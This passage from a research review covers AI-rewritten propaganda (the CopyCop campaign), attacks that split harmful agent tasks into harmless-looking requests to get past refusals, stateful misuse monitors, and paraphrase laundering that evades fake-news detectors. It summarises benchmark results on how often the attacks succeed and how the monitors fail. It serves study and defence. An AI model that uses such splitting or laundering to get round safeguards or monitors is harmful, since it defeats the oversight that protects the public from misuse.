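- 115 articles contained comments by the model on its task or its source;
- 81 contained a persona, typically a claim to decades of expertise, and most of these came from one site;
- 42 contained stray English.

Each article went into only one group, so the total is 238 articles, or 9% of the collection. The researchers didn't check the results against human judgements and describe the counts as approximate. The stray English is the weakest category. One example is an invitation to subscribe by email, which could easily have come from the website's software rather than a language model. Without the stray English, the figure is 7.4%.

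The most informative find was an article published with the model's ten-point checklist of how it had followed its instructions. The instructions were to reword a source article in French, leave out any mention of other media and add a set of political positions, some of them unrelated to the original story. The checklist shows only how the operators produced this one article. Comments in 114 others suggest that they worked in a similar way elsewhere, but not that every article had the same ten instructions.

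### Comparing the campaign with ordinary news

Icard and colleagues then looked for the effects of these instructions across the collection. For comparison, they used 2,385 articles on similar topics from the same period, written by people for 12 publications of the SIPA Ouest-France group. (The campaign had impersonated the group's main newspaper, *Ouest-France*, and several of the researchers work for the group.)

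| Measure | Mainstream press | PROPAGIA |
|---|---|---|
| Share of sentences with a quotation | 0.32 | 0.11 |
| Objectivity score | 0.74 | 0.55 |
| Subjectivity score | 0.48 | 0.54 |
| Articles sharing over half their sentences with another | 2.5% | about 10% |

The objectivity score compares *O*, the number of factual markers in a text (mainly names, dates and figures), with *S*, the number of markers of opinion:

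objectivity = *O* / (*O* + *S*)

PROPAGIA scored lower on 19 of the 20 most common topics, so the gap doesn't come from the campaign's choice of subjects. Its articles were also more negative, and by one of the three sentiment models used, they became more negative towards the end.

These differences fit the checklist. A model told to remove references to other media will probably lose some quotations, and one told to condemn a politician will add opinion. But the two collections differ in too many ways to isolate the cause. People wrote the mainstream articles, which came from 12 publications, while the propaganda was machine-written and came from 84 websites. Propaganda has also long been poorly sourced. In an earlier study that Icard and colleagues cite, annotators found adequate sources in 35% of articles from a propaganda campaign that VIGINUM identified in 2023, compared with 80% of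 mainstream articles. News articles rewritten by the same model without political instructions would have shown how much of the difference comes from the slant.

Icard and colleagues treat the repeated sentences as a second sign of machine writing. This seems doubtful, because a model that rewrites the same article twice will usually word it differently each time. Long runs of identical sentences look more like one site copying from another, and CopyCop did mirror its French sites on each other's web addresses. The overlap is good evidence of recycling, which is useful to a defender because one exposed article can lead to others.

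### Identifying the model by how it rewrites

The leftover text shows that the operators used a language model, but not which one. To test Recorded Future's suggestion that it was Llama 3, Icard and colleagues used RAIDAR (unrelated to the RADAR detector), a method that Mao and colleagues published in 2024. It relies on the idea that a model asked to improve a text makes fewer changes if the text already reads like the model's own writing.

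The amount of change comes from the Levenshtein distance, the smallest number of single-character insertions, deletions and substitutions that turn one text into the other:

similarity = 1 − distance / length of the longer text

Changing "3 May" to "3 June" in the library notice takes four such edits. The new version has 121 characters, so the similarity is 1 − 4/121, or about 0.97. A full paraphrase would score far lower.

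Seven models each rewrote every article in both collections under seven different instructions. If Llama 3 wrote the propaganda, the Llama models should have changed it less than they changed the human-written news.

| Rewriting models | Family | Suspected beforehand? | Changed the propaganda less? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, Dolphin, Lexi | Llama 3 | Yes | Yes |
| Mistral, Zephyr | Mistral | No | Yes, and Mistral showed the largest gap |
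| Qwen | Qwen 2 | No | No significant difference |
| Gemma | Gemma 2 | No | No, it changed the propaganda more |

All three Llama models behaved as predicted, but so did both Mistral models, which nobody had suspected. Icard and colleagues conclude that the campaign probably used Llama 3 and may have used Mistral models too. Alternatively, the two families may write so similarly that RAIDAR can't distinguish them.

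Bayes' rule gives a rough idea of how much this result should add to the case for Llama. Let *L* be the hypothesis that the campaign used Llama 3, and *R* the result that Llama models changed the propaganda less:

odds of *L* after the test = odds of *L* before × P(*R* | *L*) / P(*R* | not *L*)

If *L* is true, *R* should be almost certain, so the numerator is close to 1. The best estimate for the denominator is the rate of positive results among families that nobody suspected, which was one in three. The result therefore roughly triples the odds. If Recorded Future's evidence had put the odds that the campaign used Llama 3 at 2 to 1, they would now be 6 to 1, which raises the probability from 67% to 86%. Three families are far too few for a reliable rate, and if the campaign also used Mistral, the test is better than this calculation suggests. The result helps corroborate the use of Llama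 3 but is well short of enough to identify the model.

The method also works only on averages. Whether an article came from the campaign or the mainstream press accounted for about 2% of the variation in similarity scores (partial η² = 0.022), so an investigator couldn't use RAIDAR to identify who wrote a particular article. It can only compare models chosen in advance, and comparing many takes a lot of computing time because each model took 95.5 hours of processing on average. Icard and colleagues don't report testing it on French articles known to come from Llama or Mistral, which would have shown how often it identifies the right model family.

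### How common is machine-written disinformation?

Investigators choose campaigns like CopyCop because the campaigns contain obvious machine-written text, so these cases can't show how common such text is in disinformation generally. Counting articles that contain text left over from the rewriting process gives only a minimum, because a careful operator leaves none.

The alternative is to run a detector of machine-written text over a large collection and count what it flags. Suppose that a share *π* of the articles is machine-written, and that the detector catches a share *s* of these and wrongly flags a share *f* of the human-written ones. The share it flags, *q*, is then:

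*q* = *s* *π* + *f* (1 − *π*),  so  *π* = (*q* − *f*) / (*s* − *f*)

If a detector flags 10% of articles and catches 80% of the machine-written ones, a false-positive rate of 5% implies that about 6.7% of articles are machine-written. With a false-positive rate of 10%, the same count is consistent with none being machine-written. When machine-written text is rare, small errors in the false-positive rate can therefore greatly change the estimate.

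Changes in the share of news that a detector flags as machine-written are more trustworthy than the share itself, because very little news was machine-written before ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, so what detectors flagged then was mostly error. *Machine-Made Media* (Hanley and Durumeric, 2024), which Icard and colleagues cite, documented a sharp rise in machine-written articles after ChatGPT's release, particularly on misinformation and other low-credibility sites.

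Most machine-written news probably has nothing to do with governments. *He's found 15 000+ fake AI news sites* (Jordaan, 2026) reports that more than 15,000 French-language sites publish it. Recorded Future attributed at least 141 new French sites to CopyCop in 2025, which would be less than 1% of that number. The two counts are a year apart and use different methods, but the gap is so wide that finding a machine-written news site is very weak evidence of an influence campaign.

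### Who read any of it?

In June 2024, Recorded Future found "little to no amplification" on social media of the machine-written articles on CopyCop's new sites. Recorded Future sells protection against such campaigns and has no obvious reason to play them down, so this finding deserves some weight. CyberScoop's *Russian AI-generated propaganda struggles to find an audience* likewise describes a long-running Kremlin campaign whose machine-made news sites were reaching few people. Amplification isn't quite the same as *r*, since people can find an article through a search engine without sharing it. The operators had their own visitor counts, but outsiders have not published them.

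Recorded Future's 2025 report nevertheless calls CopyCop's impact significant, but the high engagement came from the invented stories, not the rewritten news that surrounds them. People seem to have written the invented stories, and friendly influencers promoted them. One story claimed that Zelensky had bought King Charles's former home, and a single post about it had more than 250,000 views in a day. Those are views of the post, not visits to the fake newspaper that published the story, and they don't show that anybody believed it.

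Multiplying *N*, *r* and *e* for the rewritten articles may therefore miss their main purpose. Wack and colleagues think that the stolen news served mostly to make DCWeekly look like a real newspaper. If so, an article that nobody reads can still help the campaign, because someone who follows a link to an invented story finds it among hundreds of ordinary ones. This is plausible but untested. A fairly simple experiment could show people the same invented story on a full site and on an almost empty one, and compare how many believe it.

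Rewriting could also help a campaign by letting it repeat a claim in different words. People tend to find a claim more believable when they have seen it before, which psychologists call the illusory truth effect. *The persuasive potential of AI-paraphrased information at scale* (2025) considers how campaigns might exploit this effect by using models to word one message in many ways for different accounts. This would matter only if the same people saw several versions, which again depends on the campaign's reach.

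Campaigns in late 2026 put more effort into reaching the audiences of real publications. In October, OpenAI banned accounts behind an Iranian operation that it named "Bogus Bylines", one of two covered in its *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations* (2026). The operators invented seven journalists and offered their articles to real publications, using ChatGPT to improve the drafts and write to editors. About a dozen outlets published or republished nearly 100 of the articles, according to *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* (Antoniuk, 2026) in The Record, Recorded Future's news site. One outlet had almost two million followers on Facebook. The operation's own comments on social media attracted little attention. Unlike CopyCop, which rewrote existing news, the operators used ChatGPT to polish their own articles. If the drafts were already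 misleading, this was laundering.

Other operations use a real outlet's name without permission. Russian campaigns published at least 906 fake reports under the names of 163 real news organisations between March 2023 and September 2026, according to figures from the monitoring company NewsGuard in Novaknown's *Russia Put 906 Fake Reports Under 163 Real News Brands* (2026). That is about 21 a month, far fewer than CopyCop publishes. Storm-1516 was apparently still active in November 2026. YAC News' *Russian Storm-1516 influence operation boosts Trump and GOP, targets Democratic Senate candidates* (2026) attributes false claims about three Democratic candidates to it, but YAC News is little known and the attribution needs better support.

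## Splitting a harmful task into harmless requests, and monitoring across requests

The instructions that CopyCop's operators left in their articles named the political slant they wanted, so anyone who saw one of those requests could have guessed its purpose. Decomposition removes that clue by splitting the task into requests that each look harmless. Researchers have studied it mostly as a way to get help with hacking or dangerous biology, and much less for news.

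### Harm that no single part contains

Suppose Maya suspects that her friends are planning a surprise party for her. She asks one friend whether he is free on Saturday evening, and he says he is busy. She asks to borrow her sister's cake tin that day, but her sister needs it. She asks a café whether its back room is available, and learns that it has a booking for twenty people. Nobody has told Maya anything secret, but she can now be fairly sure about the party.

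If *h* is 1 for anything that spoils the surprise and 0 for anything that doesn't, the three answers *a*₁, *a*₂ and *a*₃ give:

*h*(*a*₁) = *h*(*a*₂) = *h*(*a*₃) = 0,  *h*(*a*₁, *a*₂, *a*₃) = 1

A filter that judges each answer alone works out only the first three values. It already gets all three right, so a more accurate filter of the same kind wouldn't help. A stricter filter could block answers about cake tins, but if *n* other people ask about cake tins for every person who is trying to uncover a secret, it would wrongly refuse *n* people for each one it stopped.

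### An attacker with several models

Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt (2024), in *Adversaries Can Misuse Combinations of Safe Models*, describe the threat formally. An adversary has a set of models and queries them in turn. At turn *n*, the adversary looks at everything so far, chooses a model *m*ₙ and a prompt *x*ₙ, and receives an output *o*ₙ. A harm predicate *r* is 1 if an output is what the adversary wanted and 0 otherwise. The adversary wins if:

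*r*(*o*ₙ) = 1 for some *n* ≤ *N*,  where *o*ₙ = *m*ₙ(*x*ₙ)

*N* is the number of turns the adversary can afford. Nothing in the definition requires a model to malfunction or ignore its safety training.

The idea matters only if the adversary is bounded, that is, unable to produce the harmful output unaided. Otherwise, the adversary could write the output and have any model copy it, and the definition would count that as misuse. Jones and colleagues think adversaries are bounded in two realistic situations: when they want to automate the work and must fix a strategy in advance, and when the models can do things that people can't.

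Their experiments used models that are now very old. On 300 requests for code with a deliberate security flaw, Llama 2 70B and Claude 3 Opus together succeeded 43% of the time, as judged by GPT-4. Neither model alone exceeded about 3%, even when it handled every part of the split task. The gain therefore came from combining a capable model that refused harmful requests with a weaker one that didn't. A developer who tests a model only by itself would miss this risk.

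### Checking the finished answer

One defence is to check the final text for harm rather than the individual requests. In *Safe2Harm*, Yang (2025) found that an innocuous answer can often be adapted to a harmful subject, because harmful and legitimate activities often rely on the same principles. Yang also tested how well existing detectors recognise harmful responses, using 358 difficult examples, 195 safe and 163 harmful. These include harm hidden in role-play and harmful details mixed with safe ones.

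Yang reports the detectors' errors as percentages of all 358 responses, although the paper describes them as shares of the safe or harmful ones. Converted into counts, they are:

| Detector | Safe responses flagged (of 195) | Harmful responses missed (of 163) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard 4B | 19 | 34 |
| Qwen3Guard 8B | 28 | 33 |
| Qwen3Guard 0.6B | 25 | 51 |
| DeepSeek | 31 | 70 |
| GPT-5 | 27 | 73 |
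| Keyword matching | 51 | 85 |
| Llama Prompt Guard 2 86M | 122 | 84 |
| Llama Prompt Guard 2 22M | 44 | 134 |

The most accurate detector, Qwen3Guard 4B, missed 21% of the harmful responses, though a reader of the paper would conclude that it missed only 9.5%. Both versions of Llama Prompt Guard were less accurate than a program that calls everything safe, which would be right 54% of the time. This comparison is a little unfair, because they are designed to detect attacks in a model's input.

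These error rates are probably higher than they would be on ordinary traffic, since Yang picked the examples for their difficulty. On the other hand, GPT-5, DeepSeek and Qwen3Guard all voted on the preliminary labels, which may have made their own error rates look lower. A detector of this kind also works only if the finished text passes through it, so it can't catch an attacker who puts the pieces together on a private machine, where the provider never sees the harmful version.

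### What models refuse when the task arrives in parts

*Hidden in Plain Sight* (Kothamasu, Smith and Yadav, 2026) introduces DECOMPBENCH, a benchmark for measuring how much protection refusals give against decomposition. It has 253 harmful tasks for AI agents, models that can use tools such as databases and messaging systems. The tasks include data theft, financial crime and tampering with records, and they split into an average of six subtasks each.

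Seven agents attempted every task whole and then in parts, with no memory of the earlier parts. Six of them, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, refused 88 to 96% of the whole tasks but refused at least one part of only 5.5 to 16.6% of the split tasks. Splitting the tasks raised the share that these six completed in full from at most 2.8% to between 43 and 68%. When a split attack failed, it was usually because the agent made a mistake, not because it refused.

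A weak model with its refusals removed didn't refuse any of the whole tasks, but they were too hard for it to complete. This suggests that attackers would have had a reason to involve a stronger model.

Kothamasu and colleagues designed the subtasks to be harmless in isolation. Three guard models, judging each subtask without seeing the others, classified about 97% of them as benign. People who checked a sample of 150 agreed with the models at least 94% of the time, so the guards mostly judged the individual subtasks correctly.

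A guard that flags 3% of subtasks does still have some chance of catching a task with six of them. If the flags were independent, the chance of at least one would be:

1 − 0.97⁶ ≈ 0.17

But ordinary users accumulate flags too. If a guard wrongly flagged only 1% of innocent requests, somebody who sent a hundred would have a 63% chance of at least one flag. Counting flags is therefore a poor way to find attackers. A monitor needs to check whether the suspicious requests add up to a harmful task. Stateful monitoring is meant to do this by judging each request together with earlier ones, but DECOMPBENCH doesn't test any stateful monitors.

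### Remembering what each user has asked

Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues (2025) built the Benchmarks for Stateful Defenses, described in *Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse*, from questions that a weak model can't answer, a safety-trained model refuses, and a strong model without safety training can answer. Few of the 4,800 machine-written candidates met all three conditions, so they kept 50 on biology and some more on cybersecurity.

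They measure how much a strong model helps an attacker as "misuse uplift":

Δ = *r*(attack) − *r*(weak)

Here *r*(attack) is the share of questions the attacker gets right with the strong model's help, and *r*(weak) is the share the weak model gets right by itself. GPT-5 answered 1.3% of the biology questions correctly when asked directly, because it nearly always refused. With decomposition, the attacker got 50.6% right. The questions are multiple-choice, and their answer key is based on agreement between three models, so the figures are weak evidence of whether anyone could do real damage with the answers.

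Llama Guard 3, judging one prompt at a time, had a ROC-AUC of 0.60 on decomposed questions and 0.71 on jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get round a model's safety training. Further training on examples of each attack raised the scores to 0.76 and 0.89. The task was made deliberately hard by using parts of other biology questions that models answer freely as the safe prompts.

The researchers then added a memory that stored up to 30 of each user's most suspicious prompts, and had a model judge them together. This raised Llama Guard 3 only slightly, from 0.76 to 0.79, but raised Llama 3 70B from 0.71 to 0.86. The benefit seems to depend on how well the model can reason about the stored prompts, so current models would probably do better than both.

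False alarms rose considerably for every classifier when harmful prompts were only a small part of an attacker's traffic. The scores also don't measure how early a monitor would have flagged the attack, which matters because a flag after the last request is of little use.

### Flagging harm at the right moment

*Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi, 2026) is about timing. It collects about 6,200 simulated conversations between a user, an agent and its tools. Some contain decomposition attacks, and others contain prompt injection, in which the harmful instruction reaches the agent through something it reads, such as an email.

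For each harmful conversation, they marked a "harm window". It opens when the agent first commits to doing something harmful (*E*) and closes when the agent carries out the overall goal (*O*). If a monitor raises its first flag at message *t*, it gets credit only if:

*E* ≤ *t* ≤ *O*

They tested 17 monitor configurations and allowed each to flag at most 10% of benign conversations. The table gives results for four of them on decomposition attacks, all run on the open-weight model Gemma 4.

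| What the monitor judges | ROC-AUC | Attacks flagged at any point | First flag inside the window |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent's latest message, alone | 0.904 | 78% | 33% |
| All the tasks so far, taken together | 0.960 | 96% | 17% |
| The agent's latest action, given the whole conversation | 0.952 | 94% | 43% |
| Suspicious extracts from the conversation | 0.953 | 93% | 50% |

The scores in the last two columns can come from different alarm thresholds, each chosen to give the best result. Choosing the threshold on separate data lowered Gemma's timing score by about 12 percentage points on average.

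The monitor with the highest ROC-AUC had the worst timing. Nearly all the badly timed flags were early, often during preparation that did no harm in itself. The benchmark is arguably too strict about early flags. Many of this monitor's seemingly early flags were on the user's message just before the agent acted on it. Allowing flags up to four messages before the window raised the credit of five monitors by 14 to 27 percentage points. But a monitor that flags harmless preparation for an attack will also flag people who are preparing something legitimate.

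The monitors performed even worse when the agent behaved well. Pramod and colleagues copied harmful conversations and changed them so that the agent refused the harmful request. Monitors meant to judge the agent's actions still flagged 28 to 48% of these copies on most models, even when the agent had refused at the first opportunity. The users had made harmful requests, but nothing harmful happened, and human reviewers would have had to deal with the alarms.

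Judging the agent's actions did have a clear advantage on prompt injection. The monitor that judged actions with the whole conversation in view scored 0.985, while the one that judged the tasks together scored 0.521, barely better than chance. All these results come from simulated conversations written by a single model, and a language model marked where the window opens in the decomposition attacks.

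A limit of 10% is also very generous to the monitors. If a share *π* of conversations is harmful, and a monitor catches a share *s* of those and wrongly flags a share *f* of the rest, the share of its flags that are correct is:

*sπ* / (*sπ* + *f*(1 − *π*))

Suppose one conversation in 10,000 is harmful. If a monitor catches 95% of harmful conversations and flags 10% of harmless ones, only about one in a thousand of its flags would be correct. A company couldn't reasonably block people based on those flags, and it would struggle to review so many conversations by hand.

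### Monitoring across accounts

A monitor that remembers each user's requests separately fails if they come from several accounts. This has already happened. In 2025, Anthropic uncovered a hacking campaign against about thirty targets by piecing together evidence from separate sessions. *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks* (Brown, Bhargav and colleagues, 2026) uses this case to motivate a monitor that compares requests across all users.

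Their monitor gives each request a suspicion score and groups it with similar requests from any account. Most requests get no further checks, so about 99% of traffic is barely delayed. If a request looks moderately suspicious, or enough suspicious requests collect in a group, a language model reads the most suspicious requests together and decides whether they belong to one campaign.

The researchers hid simulated hacking campaigns in ordinary traffic. With ten benign conversations for every harmful one, the monitor caught 81 to 87% of campaigns while refusing something in 2.4 to 3.1% of benign conversations. A conventional monitor caught 75% with a similar rate of refusals in benign conversations. With a hundred benign conversations for every harmful one, the monitor caught 66% and the conventional one 55%, with refusals in 1.5% of benign conversations.

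At a more sensitive setting, the new monitor caught 85% of campaigns in the larger stream and refused something in 4.3% of benign conversations. The conventional monitor had to refuse something in 9% of benign conversations to catch as many campaigns. In a stream of 27,200 benign conversations, the new monitor would interrupt about 1,170 and the conventional one about 2,450.

The new monitor was also roughly 30% faster by a measure of the slowest detections, intervening after about 25 harmful steps, compared with 37 for a conventional monitor. But 25 steps may still be enough to do considerable damage. The new monitor's advantage also narrowed as benign traffic grew, and real traffic contains far more than a hundred benign conversations for each harmful one.

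*TwinGate* (Sun, Li and colleagues, 2026) works without user identities. It trains one program to recognise requests that serve the same harmful aim even when they are worded very differently. A second program, not trained for this purpose, checks that innocent requests on a related topic aren't grouped with them. TwinGate detected more than 76% of harmful aims with a false-positive rate below 0.2%. If one case in 10,000 were harmful, about one flag in 27 would be correct, far better than one in a thousand. The comparison is loose, because the two tests used different traffic and TwinGate's figure is for whole aims rather than conversations. All the split tasks also came from one automated system, so TwinGate might do worse against an attacker who splits tasks differently.

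Sun, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Decomposition Attacks Across Unlinkable Identities*, prove that if a service can't link a persistent attacker's accounts, no monitor that relies only on the requests can both reliably stop decomposition attacks and seldom refuse legitimate users.

### The cost to everyone else

The obvious remedy is to make accounts easier to link, for example by checking identities or requiring payment. Sun, Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that this reduces access and privacy. A journalist's source may have good reason not to give a name, and some people have no identity documents or bank card. Credentials that prove something about a user without revealing their identity might reduce the problem, but someone would still have to issue them.

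Monitoring without identities gives users only limited privacy. TwinGate needs no names, but it must compare each request with earlier ones from all users, and people often identify themselves when they tell chatbots about their health, work and marriages. Pramod and colleagues call a monitor "a surveillance mechanism over user interactions" and warn against using their ROC-AUC figures to justify letting such monitors control real traffic. Keeping only the most suspicious requests, as the 2025 per-user memory does, would reduce how much a company stores, but the company would still have a record of each customer's most alarming questions.

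Legitimate researchers are especially likely to look like attackers. Brown, Bhargav and colleagues counted security exercises as forbidden so that they would have realistic material, although students and professionals use them to learn to defend systems. They say they aren't recommending this rule. A provider that adopted it would catch more attacks but also lock out many of the people who find and fix security flaws.

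Research on disinformation has the same difficulty. Wang and colleagues needed thousands of fake articles to test detectors, and a monitor that compared their requests could reasonably have flagged them as a propaganda campaign. A provider could approve known researchers in advance, but this would favour those at large institutions. The benchmarks raise a similar problem, because Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues share their questions only under controlled access, which is sensible but slows independent checks of their results.

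The benefit is also uncertain for news. A single request to retell a story from a conservative point of view is ordinary, but thousands of requests with the same political instructions might suggest an operation like CopyCop. A monitor that tracks past requests could detect this repetition, but it would also detect similar repetition from partisan magazines and public relations firms. None of these studies tests a stream of news rewrites, and no provider can monitor the self-hosted models that CopyCop probably uses now.

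## Judging a rewritten article from its text alone

A defender who can't monitor the model often has only the finished article. A text-only detector checks that article for signs of falsehood without searching for its source or other reports. Such detectors often score above 0.9 in published tests, but a good score may depend little on recognising falsehood.

### What a text can give away

A text-only detector can use an article's wording, its tone, any contradictions in it, and facts that the detector's underlying model memorised in training. The library notice with the false date of 3 June offers none of these. Its wording and tone are the library's own, nothing in it contradicts the date, and no model has memorised when a small library reopens. If both dates were equally plausible beforehand, then:

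P(false | notice with 3 June) = P(false | notice with 3 May)

The best possible text-only detector would give both notices the same score, and no amount of training would change that.

Wording and tone often reveal more about the kind of publication than about whether a story is true. *Are LLMs More Skeptical of Entertainment News?* (2026) cites a 2018 study in which writing style separated hyperpartisan from mainstream articles with an F1 of 0.78, but fake from real news with an F1 of only 0.46. Machine-written misinformation may also look more respectable than human writing. *A linguistic comparison between human- and AI-generated content* found that misinformation written in Portuguese by GPT-4o, Mistral Large and Llama 3.3 was more positive, more formal and better organised.

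Memorised facts help a detector judge old claims but not recent news, which is one reason why old test sets overstate detectors' performance. In *SSA*, Xu, Yan and colleagues use the term semantic contamination for cases where a model's training data included material related to a test item.

### Recognising machine prose instead of falsehood

If people wrote all the genuine articles in a dataset and language models wrote all the fakes, a detector can score well just by recognising machine prose, as the VLPFN results suggested. Researchers call this a confound between register (how a text is written) and veracity. Su and colleagues pointed out in 2024 that earlier research had assumed either that people wrote all news or that all machine-written news was fake.

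The size of the distortion is easy to work out for a detector that recognises machine prose perfectly and knows nothing else. If every fake is machine-written, and so is a share *r* of the genuine articles, then:

ROC-AUC = (1 − *r*) × 1 + *r* × ½ = 1 − *r*/2

The detector always ranks a fake above a human-written genuine article, but it can only guess when the genuine article is also machine-written. It scores 1 when *r* = 0 and still scores 0.9 when a fifth of genuine news is machine-written (*r* = 0.2). Its score falls to 0.5, which is no better than chance, only when all genuine news is machine-written (*r* = 1).

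*Cross-LLM Paraphrase Laundering* (preprint, June 2026) makes this comparison with real detectors. The study trained seven detectors on three datasets and tested each one twice. In the first test, the genuine articles were unaltered human writing, and the fakes had been paraphrased by several models in turn. In the second, the genuine articles went through the same chain of paraphrasing, so both classes had the same machine-written style.

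On the WELFake dataset, ROC-AUC fell from about 0.99 in the first test to about 0.62 in the second, where 0.5 is chance, and the largest models scored close to chance. The drop was mild on IFND and almost zero on GossipCop, a celebrity news dataset, so the confound is more serious in some datasets than in others.

The WELFake result shows that the detectors relied on something that paraphrasing removes or equalises, so the 0.99 score didn't measure how well they recognised falsehood. They may have relied on machine style, on the habits of particular publishers, such as putting the agency name and place at the start of a wire report, or on both. Paraphrasing removes those habits too, so a detector that had learned them would do just as badly in the second test.

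### What laundering does to a detector

Das and Dodge (2025) paraphrased both the genuine and the fake items, so a difference in register can't explain their results. On COVID-19 news, the 17 detectors lost between 0.8 and 6.8 points of F1, depending on the detector and the paraphraser. The F1 of a BERT-based detector, for example, fell from 0.930 to 0.922 with GPT's paraphrases, 0.902 with Llama's and 0.877 with those from Pegasus, an older paraphrasing model.

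Pegasus was the best at helping fakes evade detection, but it also preserved meaning worst by a wide margin. Some of its success may therefore come from damaged text whose original label no longer fits. The study's other collection, politicians' statements, provides little evidence either way because the task has six grades of truth and no detector scored above 0.28 on it even before paraphrasing.

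Das and Dodge also measured how far a paraphrase changed the sentiment of a text:

*S* = (*P*ₕ − *N*ₕ) − (*P*ₗ − *N*ₗ)

Here *P* and *N* are a sentiment classifier's positive and negative scores for the human text (*h*) and the language model's paraphrase (*l*). In one example, a warning about pandemic hoaxes scored 0.01 for positive sentiment and 0.58 for negative. Llama's paraphrase, which read more like helpful advice on checking information, scored 0.21 and 0.08. That gives *S* = −0.57 − 0.13 = −0.70. The BERT detector caught the original but missed the paraphrase.

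Among GPT's paraphrases of the COVID-19 news, 6.86% had a sentiment shift larger than 0.5 in either direction, and 0.45% had one larger than 1. A shift larger than 1 always means that the sentiment has flipped, but a shift between 0.5 and 1 may not, since a text that goes from 0.9 to 0.3 is still positive. Many of the shifted paraphrases still had high BERTScores, so a researcher who used that score to check faithfulness would have accepted them. The proposal that these shifts cause detectors to fail is plausible, but the evidence for it is mainly a couple of examples.

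Newer models are better at rewriting fake news to evade detectors, at least detectors that weren't trained on machine-written text. In *Vulnerability of Fake News Detectors under Flagship LLM Laundering*, Mehdiyev (2026) had three commercial models each produce one rewrite of the same 1,000 fake articles from 2016 and 2017. A panel of three models checked whether each rewrite kept the false claim, and found that all three rewrites did for 906 of the articles. The table gives each detector's F1 on these 906 articles mixed with an equal number of genuine ones. The first two detectors only count words and pairs of words.

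| Detector | Original fakes | GPT-4o rewrites | Claude Sonnet 4.6 rewrites | Gemini 2.5 Pro rewrites |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word counts, logistic regression | 0.977 | 0.857 | 0.916 | 0.856 |
| Word counts, support vector machine | 0.996 | 0.936 | 0.975 | 0.955 |
| RoBERTa-large | 0.987 | 0.908 | 0.929 | 0.857 |
| DeBERTa-v3-large | 0.985 | 0.894 | 0.738 | 0.863 |

The lowest score, 0.738, means that DeBERTa caught only about 59% of the fakes that Claude rewrote, compared with at least 97% of the original fakes. We can infer this because the genuine articles were the same in every column, and the score of 0.985 on the original fakes means that DeBERTa wrongly flagged at most 27 genuine articles.

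All three models made the articles less like hyperpartisan writing. Sentences became 26 to 32% shorter, exclamation marks fell by about half, and words expressing certainty fell by 35 to 50%. But larger changes in style didn't reliably do more damage to the detectors. Claude changed the style most, yet it harmed three of the four detectors less than the other two models did. Mehdiyev suggests that a rewrite harms a detector most when it changes the features that detector relies on. This is plausible, but the study didn't measure which features each detector used.

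In this test, only the fake articles were rewritten by a model. The detectors might also flag honest reports that a newsroom had polished with the same models, and the results can't show how often that would happen.

### Training a detector to ignore style

If style misleads a detector, one remedy is to show it the same story in several styles and penalise it for changing its mind. SheepDog does this. Wu, Guo and Hooi (2023), in *Fake News in Sheep's Clothing*, had GPT-3.5 rewrite each training article in one sober tone and one lurid tone, keeping the content. They then trained a RoBERTa classifier to reduce the sum of three losses:

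*L* = *L*(style) + *L*(news) + *L*(reasons)

The first loss grows as the classifier's predictions for the two rewrites move away from its prediction for the original. The second is the ordinary penalty for misclassifying the original. The third trains the classifier to predict why a fake article is false, using reasons that a language model supplied, such as a lack of credible sources.

For the test, they rewrote fake articles in the style of a respected outlet and genuine articles in the style of a tabloid. The table shows F1 scores, in per cent, before and after this rewriting. The LUN dataset includes satire, hoaxes and propaganda.

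| Detector | PolitiFact | GossipCop | LUN |
|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa | 87.4 → 76.2 | 74.1 → 71.0 | 82.1 → 52.5 |
| SheepDog | 88.4 → 81.0 | 75.8 → 74.5 | 93.0 → 85.6 |

Nearly all the benefit came from the rewrites. Without them, SheepDog scored 53.3 on the restyled LUN articles, about the same as plain RoBERTa. Removing the reasons lowered its score by less than a point. Llama 2, which had no special training, had the worst result in the study, a fall of 38 points on LUN.

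These falls probably overstate what a propagandist could achieve by disguising fakes, because the tests also disguised the genuine news. On LUN, RoBERTa's score only rose from 52.5 to 53.6 when the fakes were rewritten in the style of *The New York Times* instead of CNN. It rose to 68.3 when the genuine articles were rewritten in the style of *The Sun* instead of the *National Enquirer*. Much of the fall therefore seems to come from the detector flagging genuine articles as fake when they are written in a tabloid style. Someone might restyle a true report to discredit it, but that is a different attack from disguising a fake.

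SheepDog's tones are fixed in advance, so a detector could learn those particular tones and fail on others. Park, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Style Augmentation via Large Language Model for Robust Fake News Detection*, let a language model search for new ones. Their method, AdStyle, first appeared in 2024. In each of ten rounds, the model sees earlier rewriting instructions with their scores and proposes 30 more. The score for an instruction is:

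*s* = |0.5 − ROC-AUC|

Here, ROC-AUC measures the detector's performance on articles rewritten with that instruction. A low *s* means the detector performs close to chance. Instructions that reverse its classifications score badly because they have probably changed the content as well as the style. AdStyle picks three instructions that confuse the detector, preserve meaning and differ from one another, and trains on the articles they produce.

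AdStyle's ROC-AUC on PolitiFact averaged 0.940 against four publisher styles, compared with 0.901 for SheepDog and 0.855 for an ordinary detector. With only a tenth of the data, its lead over SheepDog grew to 0.13. On the full GossipCop set, the lead was only 0.005. Choosing three of the proposed instructions at random did nearly as well as the careful selection, at 0.930, but hiding the earlier scores from the model lowered the result to 0.883. AdStyle kept its lead when Gemini Pro did the restyling instead of GPT-3.5, which is some evidence that it hadn't just learned GPT-3.5's writing style.

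In later tests, SheepDog lost accuracy under sentiment attacks. *Robust Fake News Detection using Large Language Models under Adversarial Sentiment Attacks* reports that AdSent, which neutralises tone, also beat SheepDog on SheepDog's own publisher-style tests. *MANTIS* (2026) trains on the kinds of rewrite that a detector handles worst. It beat SheepDog on all four publisher-style tests, but beat AdSent on only two. The PolitiFact test set has so few articles that small leads on it are weak evidence that one detector is better than another.

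Detectors without special training remain easy to mislead, and their confidence gives no warning. In November 2026, Singh, Goyal and Sharma (2026), in *A Layer-wise Study of How Style Rewriting Breaks the Calibration*, ran SheepDog's tests on three small open-weight models from the Llama 3, Qwen 2.5 and Mistral families. They measured calibration error, which sorts verdicts into bands by confidence and compares each band's average confidence with its accuracy:

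calibration error = Σ (*n*ᵦ / *n*) × |accuracy in band *b* − confidence in band *b*|

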